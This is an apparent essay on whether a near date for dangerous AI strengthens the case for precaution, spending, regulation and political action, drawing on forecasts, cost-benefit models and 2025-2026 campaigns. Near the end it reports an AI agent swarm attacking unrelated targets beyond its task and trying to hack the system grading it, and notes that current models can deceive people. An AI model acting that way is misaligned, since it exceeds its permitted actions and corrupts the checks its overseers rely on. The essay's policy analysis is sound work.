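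Cappelen and colleagues agree with her about the politics, and add that a European ban would do little if the United States and China kept developing AI. But they think an ideal application of the principle would require a ban at some point, for two reasons. The total risk rises with each year of development, so it must eventually pass whatever limit the principle sets, even if it is hard to tell when. Each step also makes later steps more likely, because AI becomes more embedded in society and harder to remove. A decision-maker should count that effect as part of the risk of the present step.

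In the example, suppose this year's step makes it five percentage points more likely that developers will complete the whole series. That adds 5% × 1% = 0.05% to the risk, which is fifty times as much as the step adds directly but still only half the limit. So counting a step's effect on later steps may not be enough to forbid any single step. Cappelen and colleagues' other reason assumes that we should compare the limit with the accumulated total, but Vredenburgh says the principle leaves that question open. However, the total is the risk that people actually face, which is a good reason to use it.

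The choice of time period matters a great deal for an argument with a near-term date. Someone who considers only the next five years of AI development may see too little risk to justify precaution, but might see more than enough over fifty years.

### Can anyone know the probability?

All of these tests require a probability, and the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, deny that anyone has one good enough for governments to use. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate:

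- Past cases. Insurers can predict car accidents from earlier accidents, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI.
- A theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.
- Personal judgment. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

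A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either in judging their estimates of very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the better forecaster scored higher. Someone who put every one-in-a-million risk at 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

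They also object on political grounds. A government that restricts people's freedom should be able to explain why, and they don't think it can do so with an estimate that reasonable people are free to reject. So they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI development. Nuclear regulators put it on the company, which has to show that its plant is safe before running it. Where the burden lies partly determines how much an unreliable estimate matters, because if it lies with the developers, not knowing the risk is a reason to hold back.

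Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes the milder view that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but that policymakers have other tools for handling uncertainty and need not ask only for probabilities.

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that uncertainty is a reason to doubt confident predictions in either direction. Dung applies this to dates, arguing that because technology is hard to predict, we should be neither certain that AI capable of disempowering humanity will arrive by 2100 nor extremely confident that it won't. Dung adds that the time left until 2100 is longer than the history of AI research, which began around 1956.

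That is a good reason not to put the arrival probability near zero, but it doesn't show how high the probability should be. Karnofsky warned against this step, writing that being unable to prove a probability is very low doesn't make it reasonably high. More importantly, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against estimates of what happens after powerful AI arrives. They accept that forecasters can build up a useful record on AI's progress if the questions are clear. Carlsmith's reviewers also disagreed most about how dangerous AI would be.

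The claim that nobody should be as confident as Thorstad that AI won't disempower humanity needs more support than an appeal to uncertainty. Many frightening claims are hard to disprove, and we don't give each of them a 1% chance for that reason alone. But Carlsmith and Dung do offer other reasons, such as the usefulness of power for many goals, and a critic has to answer them, not just point out that the numbers are unreliable.

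Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One commenter on the essay asked how they could be so sure of this when the risk is so uncertain, and whether policies should also help if the risk is high. The second question points to a gap in their test, because a policy can be worthwhile at a risk of 3 in 100 million and still be far too weak at 0.8%. A government that asks only whether its policies make sense when the risk is negligible is basing its decision on the lowest estimate.

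## Does a near date make AI risk outrank other concerns?

A government that takes the risk from AI seriously still has to weigh it against its other spending priorities. The date affects that comparison because it determines whose lives are at stake. If AI disempowers humanity by 2100, as Dung argues, most children born today will live to see it. Dung thinks disempowerment would most likely mean extinction, which would make misaligned AI one of the most likely causes of death for those children. Anyone who cares about them then has an ordinary reason to reduce the risk. If disempowerment comes in five centuries, nobody alive today will see it, and the reason to prevent it has to be concern for people who do not exist yet.

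In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad recounts the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of two wars. One kills 99% of humanity, but the survivors can probably rebuild civilization. The other kills everyone. If only living people matter, the second war is about 1% worse. If future people matter too, it may be vastly worse, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. An AI catastrophe in the next decade would harm living people as well as prevent future lives, so a near date adds another reason to prevent it.

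### Longtermism and discounting

In a comment on Scott Alexander's 2022 post *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the philosopher William MacAskill defined longtermism as the view that we should do much more to protect the interests of future generations. He defined strong longtermism as the view that protecting those interests is the most important moral priority of our time.

Governments, by contrast, usually count future benefits for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit in *n* years counts for 1/1.03ⁿ of the same benefit today. American agencies use rates of 2%, 3% and 7%, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024). For each rate, the table gives the number of deaths today that would count as equally bad as a future catastrophe that kills eight billion people.

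| Discount rate | Catastrophe in 20 years | Catastrophe in 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.4 billion | 400,000 |
| 3% | 4.4 billion | 3,000 |
| 7% | 2.1 billion | 0.00002 |

The choice of discount rate changes the result by a factor of less than three for the catastrophe in 20 years, but by a factor of about 25 billion for the one in 500 years. At 7%, the death of everyone on Earth in 500 years counts for less than one death today. Someone who argues from a distant date therefore has to show that a low rate is right, a dispute that someone who argues from a near date can mostly ignore.

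One reason to discount the future is that money can earn a return in the meantime. Another is that people prefer good things sooner, but it is hard to see why that should make a death in 2526 matter less than a death today. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener argues that discounting for time is either unwarranted or too weak to defeat the standard case for longtermism. Riedener does think we may care less about people in the far future, because caring about them as much as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and meaningful, but still holds that we should plausibly do much more for them than we do now. Floris (2026) similarly argues that respecting the rights of distant future people should be a key priority even if they are not our moral equals.

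### What prevention is worth to people alive today

Shulman and Thornley try to argue for prevention without relying on future generations. They think strong longtermism would be too demanding for a democratic government, since it could justify cutting pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in existential risk. Instead, they use the cost-benefit test that the United States already applies to road safety and pollution.

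They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From Ord they take a 10% risk from AI over the next century, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%.

Spread evenly, this risk is about 1.85% per decade. The world will have fewer than nine billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population. Each American therefore has roughly a 1% chance of dying in a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

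The test also needs a value for a life. Agencies estimate it from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation's main figure is $11.8 million, and its lowest is about $7 million.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures, mostly against pandemics, that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% for ten years, that becomes $646 billion, about $517 billion of it for Americans already alive. With less cautious assumptions (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate),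 the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The 0.1-point figure is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking us to imagine many worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This judgment restates the estimate without giving evidence for it, however modest it sounds.

The result also depends on how much of the risk falls in this decade. If AI cannot cause a catastrophe within ten years, the total risk for the decade drops from 1.85% to about 0.8%. If the package removes the same share of this smaller risk, the cautious estimate of its benefit drops to about $284 billion, which is less than it costs. On the less cautious assumptions, the package would still be worth nearly nine times its cost, but only because it prevents wars and pandemics.

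Testing the AI spending separately is more informative. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By their cautious figures, this is worth spending if it lowers the risk of catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. If AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time, the spending would need to remove only a very small part of that risk. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, even eliminating the risk would not justify the full $10 billion.

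The money might prevent a catastrophe after the decade ends, but discounting makes that worth much less. If the 0.1-point reduction came in 50 years instead of ten, it would be worth $43 billion at a 7% discount rate, and much of the benefit would go to people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous time for AI may be more than a decade away, but they reply that this is partly offset because people will probably be better prepared by then.

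### Jones's ten-year window

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considers AI alone and gets much larger sums. He assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks what share of its income a society should spend on making that AI safer. He compares the problem to Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP responding to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

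In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and this happens at the end of ten years or not at all. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. If *s* is the share of GDP that people spend each year, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.9*s*).

Jones then finds the share at which spending more would cost people as much as it gains them.

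| Case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1% risk, 10-year window | 15.8% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% |
| 0.1% risk | 0% |
| 5-year window | 16.9% |
| 20-year window | 10.2% |
| Counting one future generation as well | 29.5% |

He also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The average result was 8.1% of GDP, but a third of the runs gave zero, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. His equations imply that no spending is worthwhile in the main case if the risk is below about 0.24%.

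A longer window lowers the yearly amount partly because people have more years in which to pay and partly because they have less life left to protect. Jones's average American is 40 and has 40 years left, so he reduces the value of that life by a quarter for a ten-year window and by half for a 20-year one. For a 40-year window, the value would be zero. Children would still have decades to lose, but the model has only one representative adult, who has no selfish reason to prevent a catastrophe in 2070.

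The 15.8% figure is hard to accept. Spending at that rate for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and, in the model, lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to count the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If we count all ten years of costs, the risk has to exceed about 2.4%, rather than 0.24%, before any spending is worthwhile.

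On the other hand, the model assumes that the first 1% of a year's GDP, nearly $300 billion, removes less than 1% of the avoidable risk. That seems far too pessimistic for a field in which Shulman and Thornley think $10 billion could pay for a decade's work. If the first few billion dollars achieve much more than later ones, some spending could be justified even if the risk were much lower.

Jones's 1% figure also needs better support. He cites the AI Impacts survey, but its respondents were not asked about the next decade. Their median estimate for the next century was 5%, or about 0.5% per decade if spread evenly. Using that figure would roughly halve his main result, even without the other corrections.

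### Do we still need longtermism?

In 2022 Alexander cited Cotra's estimates of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and told readers under about 50 that unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He thought this would interest people much more than asking them to care equally about their descendants in the year 30,000.

He also thought that longtermists and thoughtful people who care only about the next century would seldom disagree about what to do. To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and having a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for living people, and a longtermist would choose the chance of preventing the war. He doubted that real choices are often so evenly balanced.

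But showing that AI risk deserves attention is easier than showing that it deserves the most attention. Lifland (2022) tested the stronger claim in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* by estimating the cost of saving one living person, or of doing an equal amount of good.

| Cause | Cost per life, or equivalent |
|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
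| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as mosquito nets | $4,500 |

For AI, Lifland assumed a 10% risk this century and that $3 billion would remove a hundredth of it. That would save 8 million lives on average (8 billion × 10% × 1%), at $375 each. AI ranks first, but Lifland says many of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, so the ranking means little. One commenter expected further spending on existential risk to achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion dollars. That would raise AI's cost per life saved to between $3,750 and $37,500, which is around or well above the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets.

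Another commenter pointed out that many of today's eight billion people will die of other causes before the century ends. If half of them died before the catastrophe, the cost per living person saved would double to $750, and AI would rank below animal welfare. A nearer date would help AI stay above it. Lifland concludes that ranking existential risks clearly above other causes may require caring about future people.

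Alexander replied that hardly anyone would choose bigger cages for chickens over the survival of everyone they love, whatever the calculation showed. He is probably right about what people would choose, but Lifland was asking where money does the most good.

MacAskill worried instead that if AI progress slows and the near-term risk no longer looks high, people who joined the cause only because of that risk may leave it. Others may decide they want safe AI sooner because it would benefit them so much. Bostrom's case for a short wait, which considers only people alive today, supports this second worry.

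### Why longtermists also need a date

Counting future people might seem to make the date unimportant, since losing the future would be terrible in any century. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows that this is not so. In a simple model, every century is equally valuable and has the same risk *r* of ending in an existential catastrophe. If humanity survives the present century, it can expect 1/*r* centuries in total, including this one. Removing all of this century's risk therefore gains

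*r* × (1/*r*) = 1 century.

Removing the risk for one century is worth one century of human life, whether that risk is 20% or 1%. The 20% risk is larger, but if we face it every century we can expect only five centuries, compared with a hundred at 1%. So believing that the risk is high does not make removing it more valuable. One century of human life is worth a great deal, but it is not the astronomical benefit that many longtermists have in mind.

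To get the astronomical benefit, longtermists usually assume that we live in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.01% afterwards. The value of removing this century's risk then depends on how long the period lasts:

| Length of dangerous period | Expected gain |
|---|---|
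| This century only | 2,000 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 820 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 30 centuries |
| Forever | 1 century |

If the danger lasts for 20 centuries, surviving this century achieves much less, because humanity will probably perish in a later one. The longtermist estimate therefore depends on its own assumption about when the danger ends.

Thorstad thinks the arguments for this assumption are weak, especially those that do not appeal to AI. An argument that appeals to AI might be stronger if, as McAleese suggests, a safe superintelligence removed most other dangers. The dangerous period could then end soon if AI arrived early, but would last for centuries if it arrived late. Unlike the case based on living people, this argument requires that a successful transition make the world safe almost permanently, which is a much stronger claim than that AI is dangerous.

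### Does AI risk distract from present harms?

Critics have argued that warnings about disempowerment distract from harm that AI already does. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), *Nature*'s editors wrote that people should stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues develop this argument further in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* the same year. Governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems, so making extinction by AI a global priority would take time and money from work on mass surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. It could also lead to the wrong rules. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might help prevent a system from escaping human control, but it could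 make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

The essay presents extinction as a danger of "the distant future", and several of its arguments depend on this. Richards and colleagues say the unknowns multiply as we forecast further ahead, which makes planning impractical. They also expect plenty of warning. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep humanity alive until machines could run the whole supply chain. Automating that chain would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step.

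If AI disempowerment is centuries away, a legislature with time for only one AI law this year loses little by dealing with deepfakes first. If it could happen within ten years, both laws would protect people alive today, and the legislature would have to compare how likely and how serious the two harms are. Other concerns would still compete for time and money, perhaps even more so because preparing quickly can cost more, but the legislature would have a better reason to accept that cost.

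Besides arguing that superintelligence is distant, Richards and colleagues think extinction by one is extremely unlikely. They compare it to a large meteor strike, which governments spend little on because it is so improbable. Someone who agrees with them about the probability can accept a forecast of superintelligence by 2035 and still put surveillance first. Richards and colleagues do support some research on existential risk, including work on giving AI a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulation, because it would also help with present systems.

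Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, ask whether talk of existential risk actually distracts from AI's present harms. According to the argument they reconstruct from statements in the media, such talk distracts from these harms by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future AI.

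They find little evidence for either step. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains this better than fear of extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. They also argue that concern about extreme risks doesn't always take attention away from AI's other risks, and can lead people to look at those too. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

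These examples show that politicians did not forget present harms, but not how much more they would have done about them if nobody had talked about extinction. The paper also does not come from a neutral party, because one of its authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made the missing comparison for public opinion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

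The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, where participants who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

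That last result is partly about dates, because the likelihood question covered only the next ten years. Someone who expected a catastrophe in 2060 could rate it as unlikely and still be very worried. Hoes and Gilardi did not compare headlines about a near catastrophe with headlines about a distant one, so we can't tell whether a near date would distract people more. They also measured opinions right after people read a few headlines. Participants could rate every danger highly, but a legislature with time for only one law, or a foundation with only one grant, has to choose.

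## Does a near date help politically?

Advocates who want a legislature to prioritize AI risk often assume that a near date will help. Elections come every few years, and a politician can't expect much thanks for preventing a disaster in 2070. Voters may also find a distant danger harder to take seriously. According to construal level theory in psychology, people think about far-off events more abstractly than about near ones. If the assumption is right, a warning that AI may disempower humanity by 2030 should win more support for action than the same warning about 2060.

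### Do nearer forecasts change opinions?

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a related claim in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), published in *The Journal of Politics*. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults, randomly divided into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace people in many jobs, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's would be automated, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

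Nearer dates generally raised neither worry nor support for any of these policies. Reading a forecast of any kind made people more concerned about technological unemployment, but again did not change the policies they wanted. Taken separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, according to a university press release, UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). People may have found that date more credible. (The release also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the article's abstract.)

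The 2060 result doesn't show that distant dates worry people more than near ones, because a significant effect and a non-significant one may not differ significantly. The experiment could also have missed small effects. If the groups were equally large, each had about 610 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two groups. A nearer date therefore probably has no large effect on opinions like these, but it may have a small one.

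Menon and Zhang asked about automation, not disempowerment. People who expect to lose a job can hope to retrain or retire, so they may react differently to a warning that everyone will lose control for good. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines are closer to the subject, but they did not test the effect of a date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey that asked the audience of a Harvard book talk in March 2026 about the risk and its priority, before and after the event. The whole audience attended the same event, so the survey can't isolate the effect of a near date, and people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical voters.

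### When a forecast slips

A near date can also damage advocates' credibility. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is well informed. The forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, while the senator would otherwise have said 10%. If 2027 ends without AGI, the senator should lower the chance that the forecaster was well informed to 10%. If the forecaster had said 30%, that chance would still be 44%, but people often remember only the year of a forecast.

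In 2025 some officials declared near forecasts wrong before their dates had passed. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and many people found it disappointing. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that preparing for transformative AI would now seem less urgent to policymakers. Within days David Sacks, the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He argued that in a rapid take-off one model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, but that the leading models instead had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were becoming more specialized. He also wrote that this could change, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported.

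Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* objected that people who say this are usually thinking of a very short period, but then make policy as if AGI were certain to be decades away. A disappointing model is some evidence that AGI won't arrive in 2026, but very little evidence that it won't arrive in 2035.

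*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI agents that take over coding and AI research in 2027, cause an intelligence explosion and, in one ending, kill everyone by mid-2030. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave one of the highest estimates among Carlsmith's reviewers. Vice President JD Vance read it. When Kokotajlo said that he now expected events to take longer, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the world had been building itself around a fantasy. He also reported that Krishnan, who had complained about an earlier forecast, was angry about this one. The authors then moved their forecast for AI that codes autonomously to the early 2030s, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

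It is hard to say how much these episodes changed policy. President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation, so the slipped forecasts may only have given his advisers another argument for what they already wanted to do. A near date can also encourage officials to race. A critic quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* thought the AI 2027 scenario had completely failed to make the White House take a pause seriously, partly because its dramatic account of an arms race with China drew attention away from its message about safety.

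The verdicts of 2025 have not held up well. Sacks was right that the leading companies were close together, and they still are, but AI has sped up its own development anyway. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Lifland, who also worked on *AI 2027*, and his colleagues now think that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027. That is a harder milestone than autonomous coding, which the scenario's team had postponed to the 2030s.

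The White House has changed its position too. Its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. The slipped forecast therefore gave opponents a useful argument for about a year, but did not settle the debate. Still, sceptics who have watched a forecast move from 2027 to the 2030s and back have some reason not to rely on the latest version.

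### The cost of being vague

An advocate could avoid this embarrassment by saying only that dangerous AI may arrive "soon". Nobody can prove such a vague forecast wrong, but the advocate would get little credit for being right, and a government can't do much with it. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test, for example, needs an estimate of the risk per decade. Listeners will also assume a year of their own, and someone who takes "soon" to mean 2028 may feel misled in 2029, even if the speaker was thinking of 2045.

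Giving a range, as Ord does, avoids both problems, as long as the forecaster is willing to revise it. But revisions can look like excuses. *How I hope the EA community will respond* notes that Metaculus's forecast for AGI moved from 2030 to 2033 in less than a year. According to the post, one such change is fine, but repeated postponement is a reason to rethink the forecast from scratch.

Whether a forecast has been receding depends on the starting date for the comparison. The Metaculus median that Carlsmith cited in 2021 was 2038. The 2033 figure is five years earlier, though the two may come from differently worded questions.

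### Rules triggered by a capability

Some policies need no date because they take effect when AI becomes able to do something specific. Karnofsky described a general form for them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which he wrote at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay deployment or even development until they are ready. Making such a commitment takes four steps:

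1. Choose a danger and the capability that would create it. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, much as a human expert could over the phone.
2. Test models for the capability. Developers can begin with cheap tests, such as whether a model can answer the questions an expert would have to answer, and run expensive ones only if it passes. They have to test often enough that the capability doesn't appear long before they notice.
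3. Decide in advance which safeguards the capability would require. In the weapons example, ordinary users must have no easy way to get the advice, and thieves must be unable to steal the model and remove its protections.
4. If the safeguards are not ready when the capability appears, wait until they are.

Someone who expects the capability in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2060 can accept the same commitment. Suppose that testing costs $100 million over a decade. If the capability appears in that time, safeguards cost $2 billion and prevent $5 billion of expected harm. With *p* as the chance that it appears, the rule is worth having if

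*p* × ($5 billion − $2 billion) > $0.1 billion,

or if *p* is above about 3%. A law that required the safeguards immediately, whatever AI could do, would need

*p* × $5 billion > $2 billion,

so it would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 40%. The trigger greatly lowers the confidence in early arrival that a legislator needs, but not to zero. A legislator who is certain that the capability won't appear for a century will see only the cost of testing. The lead time matters here as well, because developers need to have the tests and at least a plan for the safeguards before the capability appears.

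California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, puts part of this idea into law. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk, under the law, is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident in which it does one of the following:

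- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight,
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition contains no arrival date. It also covers events far smaller than disempowerment, since $1 billion is a thousandth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they will apply, and then follow their own rules. The state requires something like an if-then commitment, but lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards.

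The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts special duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their "high-impact capabilities" could cause serious harm on a large scale, for example to public health or security. Capabilities count as high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as AI improves. The act presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Both laws use computing power as their first test because it is much easier to measure than danger, although a dangerous model might stay below the limit if it is more efficient.

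Newsom signed SB 53 less than two months after the disappointing release of GPT-5, when White House advisers were dismissing the idea that AGI was imminent. He had vetoed a stricter bill on catastrophic risks a year earlier. The signing of SB 53 suggests that a state can pass a rule without consensus that dangerous AI is near, at least if the rule mostly requires companies to disclose their precautions. A rule that could stop a company from training a model would probably face far more resistance.

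Another weakness of capability triggers is that people have to agree on when a model has crossed the line. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but thinks they can't avoid contested judgments because no one can assess the risks well. He prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap needs no date or capability test, but it restricts research from the first day, so its supporters have to believe the danger is close enough to justify that.

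### What the campaigns of 2026 relied on

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later reached 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Pacing the Frontier* gives no year. It says that the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", that nobody can predict how much this will speed things up, and that the world does not yet have the tools to slow down.

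Their case rests mainly on the possibility that a dangerous acceleration is near. They ask for an option to slow down, which is worth preparing even if nobody uses it, so they don't need to show that the acceleration is certain or say when it will begin. The statement mentions no incidents, but ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) connected it with a security incident at OpenAI.

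Amodei built the argument of his September essay around that incident. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task, including the company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system that graded its performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is the nearest date in any of these campaigns. He says only that it could happen, but if nothing similar is possible by the autumn of 2027, his opponents will surely cite it against him.

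He also argues from what models can do now, which doesn't depend on that date. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Today's models can act coherently and deceive people, so researchers can learn much more from an extra year or two. On this view, the best time to slow down is when AI is advanced enough to study but not yet too dangerous to control.

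*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block models that posed an unacceptable risk. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build future ones. Amodei gives no year for AI that builds its successors without human involvement, but thinks it may be possible "in the near future".

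Most of these measures respond to what a model can do, and would make sense even if full self-improvement were decades away. The value of the waiting period depends much more on timing. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Those months could matter a great deal if the companies are a year or two from automating their research, but would hardly matter if they are forty years away.

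Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland expects it to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company keeps it up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost laughably small. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, so six 14-day waits would total less than three months.

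Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now uses a date as a target rather than a forecast. In July 2026 it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. If superintelligence arrived in 2030, that wouldn't prove the group wrong, and it could say governments should have listened. But the proposal would interest few people who thought superintelligence would take until 2040 anyway.

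On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree to always keep humans in control of AI. He said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, but he gave no date for it, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). His plan mentions 2027 only because Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies that year and wants its members to agree on common principles.

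Burnham relied partly on what AI can already do. He quoted a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which wrote that companies already use AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go. It also found that current safety methods have significant limitations and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

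He also relied on recent incidents. Organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to be one of them. These attacks are good evidence that criminals are using AI, and a good reason to improve Britain's defences. They are weaker evidence that AI will escape human control, because in most of them the AI was presumably doing what its users wanted. An incident can therefore create political urgency without being good evidence of the danger a politician describes.

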